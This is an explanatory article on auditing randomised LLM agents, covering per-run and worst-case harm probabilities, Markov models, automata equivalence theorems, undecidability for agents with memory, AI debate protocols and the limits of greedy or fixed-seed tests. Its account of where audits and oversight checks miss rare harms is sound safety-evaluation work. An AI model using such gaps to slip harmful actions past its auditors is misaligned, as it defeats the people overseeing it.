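# Auditing AI agents that act by chance or by search: how to bound the outcomes they can reach

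## What an audit of a randomised agent has to show

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions in sequence and reading the result of each. In most current agents, a large language model (LLM) chooses the actions. It receives the task and the record so far as text, then writes text naming the next action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same agent can act differently each time it is given the same task. An audit of such an agent tries to show that some harmful result cannot occur, or that its probability is below a stated limit.

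One test on an input shows what a deterministic program will always do with that input, but it shows only one of the things that an agent choosing its actions at random might do. Agents with very different levels of risk can therefore pass the same test.

### Policies, runs and outcomes

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes an LLM agent's policy as three functions applied in sequence. An encoder writes the current situation into a prompt, the LLM answers the prompt, and a parser turns the answer into an action. If the answer names no valid action, the parser returns a preset default or an error. If the operator rewords the prompt or changes the parser's default, the policy changes even if the model stays the same.

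The *sampled policy* draws each action at random according to the agent's own probabilities. The *greedy policy* always takes the most probable action or token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models generate text). The *support* of a policy is the set of actions, or of whole runs, that have a probability above zero under that policy. An action with a probability of one in a thousand is in the sampled policy's support, but it is outside the greedy policy's support if another action is more probable.

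A *run* is one complete sequence of actions and responses, from the start of a task to its end. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents vary between runs. They represent a run as the opening prompt followed by the model's outputs alternating with the environment's responses. Both affect the next choice, so small differences grow. The runs they compared often diverged within the first few per cent of tokens and then led to different solutions. A *branch* is one of several continuations that an agent or its operator tries, whether carried out or only simulated. An agent that drafts five plans and executes one has tried five branches within a single run.

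The *bad outcome* is the precisely defined event whose occurrence the audit aims to bound. Definitions that sound alike can differ substantially. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must reach a goal without colliding. This could mean that the robot collides with probability at most 0.01, or that it reaches the goal, with no collision on the way, with probability at least 0.99. In a room where nothing else moves, a robot that never leaves its starting square meets the first requirement but fails the second because it never reaches the goal.

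Turning a plain-language worry into a formal definition is also error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Even with a good definition, a *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another model, has to decide after each run whether the event occurred. The judge's mistakes affect every count of how often the event occurred.

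The auditor needs a model of the agent's surroundings to compute a probability instead of counting. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) lists the world's possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the next state for each action. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, give the example of a slippery grid, where the action "right" takes the agent to the intended tile with probability 0.8 and the agent otherwise drifts sideways. The MDP doesn't specify how the agent chooses its actions. Adding a policy that does turns the MDP into an *induced Markov chain*, which has one set of next-state probabilities for each state.

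For a stochastic policy, this step multiplies the probability that the policy picks an action by the probability that the action leads to a given next state, then sums the products over every action the policy can pick. In the worked example in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024), the policy picks "up" in state A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2. The action therefore contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the chain's probability of moving from A to B.

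"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state must include any part of the history that matters. The number of states therefore grows quickly. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) modelled a company's purchasing process from its event log. They began with 42 states, one for each kind of activity, and had 668 after adding the context of the case, the amount of money involved and whether a human or a system had acted.

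### A two-action example

A very small example is enough to distinguish the different probabilities. In each step, an agent *proceeds* with probability 0.999 or takes a *shortcut* with probability 0.001. Proceeding finishes the task with probability 0.1, and the shortcut causes the bad outcome with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the step changes nothing. A run ends when the task is finished or the bad outcome occurs. For example, the agent could be repairing a server, where proceeding is a careful attempt at the repair, the shortcut is a forced reset, and the bad outcome is a wiped disk.

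The example is an MDP with three states (working, finished, harmed) and two actions. The numbers 0.1 and 0.5 describe the environment and stay the same whatever the agent does, while 0.999 and 0.001 describe the sampled policy. The greedy policy can choose the same two actions but always proceeds.

### Where an agent's randomness comes from

Real agents have more sources of chance than this one. The most familiar is token sampling. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how spread out these probabilities are. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which should give the greedy policy.

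In practice, temperature 0 does not make an agent repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers traced the variation to server load, because the number of requests processed together changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. After they rewrote the relevant code so that the order no longer depended on load, all 1,000 answers were identical. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same kind of variation in agents. Over ten runs of the same 500 programming tasks at temperature 0, one of their agents solved 19.8%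 in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

An agent's tools and environment also add randomness. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, slow or unstable responses and limits on how often an agent may call a service. This randomness remains even when the agent's policy is perfectly repeatable. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds of their LLMs so that the same prompt always produced the same answer, but in one of their test environments, a frozen lake with holes, the agent still moved in the direction it chose only about a third of the time.

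The test setup can also affect the results. Mustahsan and colleagues list retries, time limits and loose answer-matching among the things that make scores vary from trial to trial. In their experiments, they cut queries off after 120 seconds and counted failed runs as wrong answers, which is a cautious way to count successes. But an auditor who is counting harm and records an interrupted run as "no bad outcome" can undercount it, since the harm might have come later in the run.

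### Four questions behind one test result

Suppose an auditor runs an agent 100 times and sees no bad outcome. It is tempting to read this result as an answer to any of four questions:

- Can the bad outcome happen at all?
- How probable is it in one run?
- How probable is it in N runs?
- How probable could any policy make it?

The outcome can happen if some run with nonzero probability ends in it. For the two-action agent, it can happen under the sampled policy but not under the greedy one. One bad run would prove that the outcome is possible, but a hundred clean runs cannot rule it out, and about 61% of all 100-run tests of the sampled policy would come out clean.

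The *per-run probability*, written p, is the probability that one run of the sampled policy ends in the bad outcome. In the example it is about 0.5%, calculated from the induced Markov chain. A small chance per step can make p large when runs are long. Run lengths can vary widely. The purchasing cases that Pal and Bhattacharya studied had 6.34 recorded events on average, but the longest had 990.

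A value of p also applies only to one policy, on one task, in one environment. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, in 122 runs total. The fraction of runs with some unwanted action would be an average over as many as fourteen combinations of model and network, and may not be close to p for any of them.

The step from one run to many is short if the runs are independent. One run avoids the bad outcome with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one bad outcome is therefore

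1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the two-action agent, this formula gives about 39% over 100 runs and about 99% over 1,000, passing 50% at the 139th run. Keeping the figure below 1% over a million runs would require p to be below about one in a hundred million. Deployments do reach such numbers of runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process every day. The paper uses a more general formula for the total risk, 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability that query i produces the behaviour and 1 − p_i is the probability that it does not. When all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the expression above.

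An average over different tasks does not belong in the simple formula. Bjarnason and colleagues give figures that show how far off it can be, though they counted successes instead of harm. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on a first attempt. Treating that average as p would predict that five attempts solve about 88% of the tasks at least once. The measured figure was 52.9%. Some tasks were nearly always within the agent's reach and others nearly never, and repetition does little for either kind. They call the "at least one of k attempts" measure an optimistic bound, because for them one success is enough. Where the event is a harm, the same measure is the pessimistic one. (Runs that influence one another, for example because an operator retries until something works, need a different calculation.)

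The *worst-case probability* is the highest probability of the bad outcome under any policy that uses the available actions, whatever the agent's current policy is. For the two-action agent it is 1, since a policy that keeps taking the shortcut eventually causes the harm. This matters even if nobody has built that policy, because retraining, a new prompt, a hostile user or a search over branches can all make a rare action common. In that case, p for the old policy no longer describes what the agent does.

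| Two-action agent | Can it happen? | One run | 100 independent runs | 1,000 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled policy | Yes | about 0.5% | about 39% | about 99% |
| Worst-case policy | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gaps like these also occur in trained agents. In 2024 experiments, Gross and Spieker computed the probability of a collision for agents trained on simple games. They considered three cases: only the most probable action in each state, the full stochastic policy, and the whole MDP with no policy fixed. The results were 0, 1 and 1 in a wall-climbing game, and 0.84, 0.84 and 1 in a game of dodging obstacles with a limit of 100 steps. Checking only the most probable actions therefore gave the right figure for the full policy in the dodging game but completely missed the risk in the climbing game. The climbing game had no step limit, which probably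 helps explain the jump from 0 to 1, because a small chance of collision repeated over enough steps makes a collision almost certain.

An upper bound on the worst-case probability holds for every policy in the model, including the sampled one, and the formula turns a bound on p into a bound for N independent runs. But a small p does not rule out a high worst-case probability, and a proof about the greedy policy does not limit p.

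### The order of the work

The auditor first defines the bad outcome and how the judge will recognise it. The auditor then models the agent's choices. This model may include only the greedy policy, the sampled policy with its probabilities, or every policy that the actions allow. Next, the auditor tests the agent or computes the probability of the bad outcome from the model. If the outcome is too rare to appear in a test, the auditor needs a separate method to estimate its probability. If the agent makes repeated attempts or searches over branches, the auditor needs to adjust the resulting figure. If the audit doesn't produce an acceptable bound, the auditor can still ask for restrictions on the agent.

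An audit's result can be an estimate or a *sound upper bound*, which the true probability cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. Gross makes this distinction between simulation, which estimates a probability from sampled paths, and model checking, which computes it on the whole induced chain up to a small numerical error. Sound bounds for complete tasks are scarce so far, and Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an LLM agent's plans at the level of the whole task. For the two-action agent, "the audit found 0", "about 0.5%", "about 39%" and "1" could all be correct reports, so readers need to know which of these numbers an audit bounds.

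## Choosing a model of the agent's choices, and what the equivalence theorems prove

After defining the bad outcome, the auditor has to decide how to model the agent's choices. Theoretical computer science has two standard models of a machine with several possible next moves. One records only which moves are possible, and the other gives each move a probability. Well-known theorems show that a deterministic machine can replace either kind, though it may need more time or memory. They do not prove that a test of a deterministic version of an agent also covers the random one, though an auditor could easily read them that way.

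### Possible branches and probable branches

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a fixed set of internal states and an unlimited tape, which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. In a deterministic Turing machine, the current state and the symbol being read determine the next move. A *nondeterministic* Turing machine may have several permitted moves for the same state and symbol, so its possible computations form a tree. It accepts an input if at least one branch ends in an accepting state. A *probabilistic* Turing machine has the same kind of tree but chooses each move at random, so each branch has a probability. The probability that it accepts an input is the sum of the probabilities of its accepting branches.

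For an audit, let "accept" mean that the bad outcome occurs. The nondeterministic machine then models whether that outcome can occur, and the probabilistic machine models how often it does. Suppose a tree has a million equally probable branches and exactly one leads to the bad outcome. The nondeterministic machine accepts, and the probabilistic machine accepts with probability one in a million. If half of the branches led to the bad outcome, the nondeterministic machine would still accept, but the probabilistic machine's acceptance probability would rise to 0.5.

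Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, introduced nondeterministic choice for a simpler machine, the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. They stated that their nondeterministic automaton "is not a probabilistic machine". It accepts an input if at least one combination of choices succeeds, however many others fail. But software engineers often use "nondeterministic" to describe a program whose output varies from run to run, which is closer to a probabilistic machine. The engineers at Thinking Machines used the word in that sense.

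Finding one bad branch also seems to be easier than measuring how common bad branches are. If all branches are equally probable, the probability of the bad outcome is the number of bad branches divided by the total number of branches, so the auditor has to count the bad ones. Leslie Valiant defined the class of such counting problems in 1979 (Fortnow and Homer, *A Short History of Computational Complexity*, 2002). A machine can count the bad branches with a moderate amount of memory, but the hardest counting problems are at least as hard as every problem in a large hierarchy that starts with finding one bad branch.

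A second imbalance is that anyone can check a claim that some branch is bad by replaying a single bad run, but nobody knows a general way to prove that no branch is bad with a certificate that is as short and as easy to check.

### Simulating every branch

Rabin and Scott showed how to replace a nondeterministic automaton with a deterministic one, using a method now called the subset construction. Each state of the new automaton is a set of old states. It starts in the set of all old starting states. When it reads a symbol, it moves to the set of all old states that some member of the current set can reach on that symbol. It accepts if its last set contains at least one old accepting state. Rabin and Scott proved that the two automata accept exactly the same inputs.

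The new automaton can have many more states than the original, because a set of n states has 2^n subsets. Often it can reach only a few of these subsets, but sometimes it needs nearly all of them. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs 21 states to check whether the 20th symbol from the end of a string of zeros and ones is a 1. A deterministic automaton has to keep track of the last 20 symbols, which takes 2^20 states, about a million.

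The two-action agent is an easy case. The automaton reads one tick of a clock for every step the agent takes. The construction starts with the set {working}, moves to {working, finished, harmed} after one tick, and stays there, so only two of the eight subsets appear. The second contains "harmed", so the deterministic automaton accepts after the first tick, which correctly shows that harm is possible from the first step on.

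An auditor who only wants to know whether a bad state is reachable does not need to construct the subsets. Rabin and Scott proved that if an automaton with n states accepts at least one input, it accepts one with fewer than n symbols. On a longer input, the automaton must visit some state twice, and removing the symbols read between the two visits leaves a shorter input that it also accepts. Loops can be removed from a branch of a nondeterministic automaton in the same way. Pal and Bhattacharya's purchasing model has 668 states, so any reachable state is at most 667 steps from the start. A search that visits each state at most once will find it without examining the roughly 10^201 subsets.

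A Turing machine has unlimited memory, so it may have too many possible situations to list. A deterministic machine can still try all the branches one by one if their length is limited. An agent with 10 choices at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible runs. At a billion runs per second, trying them all would take more than 3,000 years, and each further step would multiply the time by ten. Fortnow and Homer note that exponential time is the smallest deterministic class known to contain NP, the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length. No one knows whether a much faster simulation exists, which is the P versus NP question.

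Simulating nondeterminism adds much less to memory than to time. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that a deterministic machine can do the work of a nondeterministic one with only the square of its memory. To find out whether the machine can get from situation X to situation Y in 2^k steps, his simulation tries every possible halfway situation Z. For each, it checks whether X can lead to Z in half the steps, erases its working, and uses the same memory to check whether Z can lead to Y in the other half. It solves each half by halving again, so at any moment it stores only about one situation for each level of halving. A machine with s bits of memory has roughly 2^s possible situations, so about s levels are enough. Each level takes about s bits, for a total of about s² bits.

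If the agent and its surroundings fit into 1,000 bits, the simulation needs on the order of a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. It would never finish in practice, though, because each level may have to try 2^1000 halfway situations. Savitch's theorem limits only the memory needed, so it doesn't provide a fast test for the auditor.

### What these theorems do not preserve

In each of these results, the deterministic machine accepts the same inputs as the original machine. It is a new program that tracks all the original machine's branches or works through them in turn, so it is very different from the original machine with its choices fixed in advance.

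The two-action agent has a deterministic machine of each sort: the subset automaton, which reaches a set containing "harmed", and the greedy policy, which never reaches "harmed". Rabin and Scott's theorem guarantees the subset automaton's answer, but it does not show that one deterministic run visits the states that the other branches visit. An auditor who wants to rely on the theorem has to build the simulation and do the computation it requires.

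The construction also discards probabilities. If the agent took the shortcut half the time instead of once in a thousand steps, p would rise from about 0.5% to about 83%. If it took the shortcut once in a billion steps, p would fall to about five in a billion. The subset automaton is identical in all three cases because it records only which moves are possible.

A deterministic program can calculate with probabilities, but it then has to store a probability for every state instead of a yes or no. After one step of the original agent, the probabilities are 0.8996 for "working", 0.0999 for "finished" and 0.0005 for "harmed". This calculation uses the induced Markov chain and does not use the equivalence theorems.

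### Majority votes and fixed seeds

Theorists have also studied how to replace probabilistic machines with deterministic ones. This work grew out of algorithms that make random choices to get an answer quickly, such as the test for prime numbers that Solovay and Strassen published in 1977. The same year, John Gill defined the class BPP, for "bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time". A problem belongs to BPP if a fast randomised program answers "yes" with probability at least 2/3 when the correct answer is yes, and with probability at most 1/3 when the correct answer is no.

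Such a program may be wrong a third of the time, but the user can make it reliable by running it k times with independent random draws and taking the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−k/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 runs. The 18 arises because a single run errs with probability at most 1/3, which is 1/6 below 1/2, and 2 × (1/6)² = 1/18. If the gap were 1/100 instead of 1/6, the bound would be e^(−k/5000), and the user would need hundreds of times as many runs for the same bound on the error.

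Leonard Adleman used this in 1978 to remove the random draws. A run's *seed* is the complete string of random bits it uses. Adleman proved that, for each input length, there is one fixed list of seeds whose majority answer is correct on every input of that length.

The proof is a counting argument. There are 1,048,576 inputs of 20 bits. Draw a list of 251 seeds at random. On any particular input, the majority over this list is wrong with probability at most e^(−251/18), or about 0.00000088. Adding this up over all the inputs gives about 0.92 as an upper limit on the probability that the list fails anywhere. Since this is less than 1, at least one list must fail nowhere. The argument doesn't say how to find that list, and inputs of another length may need a different one. (Fixing the random seed of a deployed agent is a much simpler step, and Adleman's theorem does not justify it.)

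Neither result helps with a rare outcome. About 99.5% of the two-action agent's runs end well, so the majority of 101 runs will almost certainly be "no harm", and more runs only make that verdict more certain. An agent with p = 0 would get the same verdict. Majority voting suppresses rare results, including the harm the auditor is looking for. Adleman's list has the same defect. A list of 251 seeds drawn at random for the two-action agent has about a 29% chance of containing none that leads to harm, and it would still give the correct majority answer.

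Fortnow and Homer also describe research on eliminating both the random draws and the special list. Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved that every problem in BPP has a fast deterministic algorithm if certain other problems are hard enough. But BPP includes only problems for which a clear majority of runs give the correct answer, so the deterministic algorithm would only reproduce that majority answer.

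The auditor can instead use a one-sided rule and report "possible" as soon as a single run is bad. For the two-action agent, 221 runs are enough to find a bad one with probability at least 2/3. But the number of runs needed grows as p shrinks. If one of the 10^20 equally probable runs in the earlier example is bad, the auditor needs on the order of 10^20 runs. The auditor has no guarantee of a fixed gap, like the one in BPP's definition, between the probabilities of an impossible outcome and a rare one.

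### Why nearly every outcome is possible

For an LLM agent, the answer to "can it happen?" is usually yes, for a reason that has little to do with how dangerous the agent is. The model gives each possible next token a score, z. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j).

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability. Dividing the scores by a temperature above zero doesn't change this. A token whose score is 30 below the best one has a probability of less than e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion. If a command consists of ten such tokens, its probability is below e^(−300), or about 10^(−130). The command is still in the support of the sampled policy, even though nobody will ever see the agent write it.

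The same holds for every text that fits within the length limit, including every command that the agent's parser accepts. In the mathematical model, the agent can do anything that its tools can express. Real systems can exclude some actions from the support, because computer arithmetic rounds extremely small numbers to zero and some operators discard unlikely tokens before the draw.

If the sampled policy has full support, the bad outcome is possible exactly when some sequence of available actions could bring it about in that environment. The result is therefore the same for a careful model and a reckless model with the same tools. A finding that the outcome is impossible is very valuable because it also holds after retraining or under a hostile prompt. An auditor can sometimes establish this for an agent that has only a few narrow tools. If an agent can run arbitrary commands on a computer,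 almost any harm that a computer can do is possible, so the auditor has to consider how probable the harm is.

### Memory, and where reachability becomes undecidable

For some kinds of agent memory, no algorithm can answer even the yes-or-no question. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) separate an agent into a controller, which determines the permitted actions at each step, and a policy, such as an LLM, which selects one of them. They call the record of a run a trace, and they match three kinds of memory to three standard classes of automaton.

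| Memory kept between steps | Automaton that describes the possible traces | Example | Can an algorithm always decide whether a bad state is reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Finite automaton | A booking agent that fills in a fixed form | Yes |
| A stack | Pushdown automaton | A booking agent that opens subtasks inside subtasks | Yes |
| Unlimited reading and writing | Turing machine | A research agent that keeps adding to its notes and rereading them | No |

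Koohestani and colleagues illustrate the classes with an agent that must book a flight to London for under $500. In the simplest design, the controller moves through states for the destination, date, budget, confirmation and booking. Its memory fits into a finite number of states, so an auditor can ask for the probability that the agent books without the user's confirmation.

The second design, a pushdown automaton, has a stack, a memory in which only the most recent item is accessible. If the user wants a calendar check first, the controller puts that subtask on top of the trip plan, completes it and returns to the plan. Subtasks can nest to any depth, so a finite automaton no longer suffices, but algorithms can still decide reachability. No algorithm can decide some other questions, such as whether two pushdown automata accept exactly the same traces.

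In the third design, the agent can create any number of files and reread them in any order. Reachability is then *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every such agent. For any computer program, we can build an agent that runs the program in its files and deletes a database if and only if the program finishes. An algorithm that always decided whether the deletion is reachable would therefore also decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

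Undecidability rules out a method that works for every agent, but an auditor may still be able to prove that a particular agent with unlimited memory is safe. Any real computer has finite memory, so its states could in principle be listed, but a one-gigabyte disk has 2^(8 billion) of them, far too many to list in practice. Koohestani and colleagues recommend either limiting the agent's steps, time, tokens or storage, or analysing a simplified finite model. A limit of 50 steps makes the question decidable, but the answer covers only runs of up to 50 steps.

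An agent can belong to a more powerful class than its design suggests. Koohestani and colleagues show that several controllers with fixed memory become as powerful as a Turing machine if they can all read and write the same unlimited store. Their classification also leaves out the computing power of external tools, so a simple controller with access to a command line may have unlimited memory in practice. The LLM's context, the text it receives at each step, is also a form of memory. It is finite, but 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^500,000 different texts. The auditor has to group these into a manageable number of states, and if the grouping omits something that influences the agent's actions, conclusions drawn from the resulting model of the agent may be false.

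The support problem also affects these results. Koohestani and colleagues' theorems equate the traces that can occur with those the controller permits, which holds only if the policy gives every permitted action a positive probability. If the policy never takes some permitted actions, the automaton still contains every trace that can occur, but it also contains some that cannot. A proof that the automaton cannot reach the bad state therefore remains valid, but a path to the bad state may be a false alarm.

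### Checking a random computation through debate

The simulations so far require the auditor to work through the agent's branches or states. In a different approach, two AI systems argue about a computation, and a much weaker judge checks one disputed step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that this can work even if some steps have random results. In their model, the computation is a long series of steps, some of which require a human judgement. People may answer differently, so each judgement is a "yes" with some probability.

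System A claims that the whole computation ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and system B disputes this. The debate goes through the steps in order:

1. A states the probability that the next result is a "yes".
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of the sum decides the result, so neither system can control the draw alone.
3. B may object if it believes that A stated a wrong probability. The judge then samples that one step many times and compares the observed frequency with A's figure. If they are far enough apart, B wins, and otherwise A wins.
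4. If B never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

For example, A might exclude a study from a review of caffeine and learning after predicting that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the judge asks human raters whether the study has a clear flaw. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

The proof needs a stability condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a computation K-Lipschitz if

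change in the final probability < K × largest change in the probability of any single answer.

Without such a limit, errors too small for the judge to notice could add up over a long computation. The number of human judgements grows with K², so if K is a constant, it doesn't depend on the length of the computation. If A's claim is true, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5. If the computation ends in "yes" with probability below 1/3, even a dishonest A with unlimited computing power wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest B. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this gap.

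The constant can be large. For K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million samples of the disputed step, assuming its logarithm is natural. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem that has different constants, using proof-verification software. The method also assumes that both systems can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole computation.

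Auditing a rare outcome is also harder because many harms need only one bad step. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Raising the chance of an error at each step from 0 to 0.001 raises the chance of failure from 0 to about 63%, so K must be at least 632. The debate saves judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 here. The two-action agent is more stable. If its environment stays fixed, changing the probability of the shortcut changes p by at most about five times as much.

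But the other difficulty, the gap, arises again for the two-action agent. Its p of about 0.5% and a p of 0 are both far below 1/3, so the debate would reject the claim "this ends in harm" in both cases. The judge's tolerance is also too coarse. Errors just small enough to escape notice at every step could together shift the final probability by about 1/600. Such a shift hardly matters when the dividing lines are 1/3 and 2/3, but it would hide an outcome with a probability of one in a million. A tolerance a thousand times finer would take a million times as many judgements, because the number of samples grows with the square of the precision.

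## What testing a deterministic version of the agent proves

Auditors often switch off an agent's randomness before they test it, by setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed, so that they can repeat a test and get the same result. The agent then has a deterministic policy, which follows only one branch at each choice. A clean test of this policy proves more about the sampled policy the more often the two act alike.

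### A random agent as a mixture of deterministic ones

To pick a token at random, a program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and takes the token whose segment contains u. The two-action agent takes the shortcut if u is below 0.001 and proceeds otherwise.

The program could also draw all these numbers before the run starts, store them as a list u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and read the next one whenever the agent has to choose. This doesn't change the probability of any run, because the numbers don't depend on anything that happens during the run. Once the list is fixed, the agent always does the same thing given the same history, so each list turns the agent into a deterministic policy. Running the sampled policy is therefore the same as picking a deterministic policy at random and following it for the whole run.

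Let p(s) be the probability of the bad outcome under the deterministic policy that list s produces. Then

p = the average of p(s) over all lists s, weighted by their probabilities.

In a deterministic environment, each p(s) is either 0 or 1, and p is the share of lists that lead to the bad outcome. If the environment responds at random, p(s) can be anything from 0 to 1.

Because p is the average of p(s) over the lists, it cannot exceed the largest p(s). If an auditor can show that p(s) is at most 1% for every list, then p is at most 1% too. This also means that some deterministic version of the agent is at least as dangerous as the random agent. But the value of p(s) for one list does not bound the average by itself, because p(s) could be higher for other lists.

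For the two-action agent, a list that never triggers the shortcut gives the greedy policy, which has a 0% probability of harm. The probability is 50% if the list triggers the shortcut only at the first step, and about 19% if it does so only at the tenth, because most runs have finished by then. If the list triggers it at every step, the probability is 100%. About 95% of lists have no shortcut among their first 50 numbers, and the policies they produce have at most about a 0.5% probability of harm. The average over all lists is the agent's p, 0.498%. An auditor who fixes one random seed and runs the agent once has a 99% chance of seeing a run with no shortcut.

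The list needs a fresh number for each step, even if the agent returns to a state it has already visited. If the auditor saves money by storing the agent's first answer to each prompt and reusing it whenever the prompt recurs, the test is of a different agent. The two-action agent, for example, has only one working state, so with stored answers it would have a 0.999 probability of proceeding forever and a 0.001 probability of taking the shortcut until it causes harm. Its probability of harm would be 0.1% instead of 0.5%.

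### When the most dangerous policy is deterministic

A theorem from control theory strengthens the seed argument. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) studies systems whose state changes under the influence of a controller and random noise. It defines safety as the probability that the system stays inside a safe set of states for a fixed number of steps. It proves that a deterministic policy based only on the current state and the step number can achieve the highest possible safety, so using memory or random choices cannot increase it.

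The proof works backwards from the last step. One step before the end, each available action leads to an unsafe state with some probability. A policy that mixes several actions gets a weighted average of these probabilities, and an average is never lower than its smallest term. The policy may therefore always take the single safest action. The same reasoning then applies to the step before, and so on back to the start. (For systems with infinitely many states and actions, the proof also needs some technical conditions, for example that the next-state probabilities change smoothly with the action.)

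An auditor cares about the opposite extreme, the most dangerous policy. In a finite MDP, the same argument works with "largest" in place of "smallest". For example, the two-action agent's most dangerous policy over three steps is to take the shortcut every time. This causes harm with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, which is at least as high as the probability under any random mixture of the two actions.

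So the auditor could find the worst-case probability by testing only deterministic policies, provided the tests included one that reaches it. A model with 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps has 2^200 deterministic policies of this kind, or about 10^60. The theorem gives no reason to think the greedy policy is the worst of them, and since developers train agents to avoid harm, it may well be among the safest.

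The theorem also has two exceptions that matter for audits. One concerns policies that have no memory and see only part of the state. Suppose an agent sees the same prompt at two successive steps. Harm occurs if it takes action A and then action B, and any other pair of actions ends the task safely. A deterministic policy without memory must take the same action both times, so it never causes harm. A policy that chooses each action by a fair coin toss causes harm in a quarter of its runs. An auditor who tested every deterministic memoryless policy would wrongly clear this agent. The seed argument still holds, because a list has a separate number for each step, so it can produce A followed by B.

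The other exception arises when the auditor has several objectives at once. Suppose an operator keeps only agents that finish at least half of their tasks, and the auditor wants to know how much harm such an agent could do. Each task is a single choice between action A, which finishes the task, and action B, which causes harm. A policy that always takes A is harmless, and the operator rejects a policy that always takes B because it finishes nothing. But a policy that chooses by tossing a coin finishes half of its tasks and causes harm in the other half. The highest probability of harm under this condition is 0.5, and only a randomised policy reaches it.

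### What one clean greedy run covers

A clean greedy run does prove something about the sampled policy, because the sampled policy sometimes makes exactly the same choices. Take an environment that always responds to the same actions in the same way. Let q₁ be the probability that the sampled policy takes the greedy run's first action, q₂ the probability that it then takes the second, and so on up to the last action, number T. The sampled policy repeats the whole run with probability q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T, and the run then ends just as cleanly as it did in the test. Every other run might end in the bad outcome, so

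p ≤ 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

This is a sound upper bound, but it quickly becomes useless as runs get longer. If the sampled policy gives the top action a probability of 0.95 at every step, the bound is 40% after 10 steps and almost 100% after 200.

| Probability of the top action at each step | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps | Bound after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.996% |
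| 0.99 | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

To get the bound below 1% for a 200-step run, the top action would need a probability of about 0.99995 at every step. The auditor can't improve the bound without learning something about the other runs, because the test result would be the same even if they were all harmful.

For an LLM agent, the easiest calculation is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the greedy run. The result is valid but even looser, because the agent could have worded the same command in many other ways, and the calculation counts all of them as uncovered.

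If the environment responds at random, as it does for the two-action agent, the bound needs another term:

p ≤ (probability of the bad outcome under the greedy policy) + (probability that a sampled run departs from the greedy choice at least once).

To see why, suppose both policies meet the same random responses. They produce the same run until the sampled policy first makes a different choice, so only runs where it does so can add to the risk. For the two-action agent, the first term is 0. The second is the probability that the agent takes a shortcut before it finishes, which is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0999), or about 0.99%. The bound is therefore about twice the true p of 0.498%. In a random environment, however, a single clean run does not show that the first term is 0, so the auditor has to establish that from a model or from many greedy runs.

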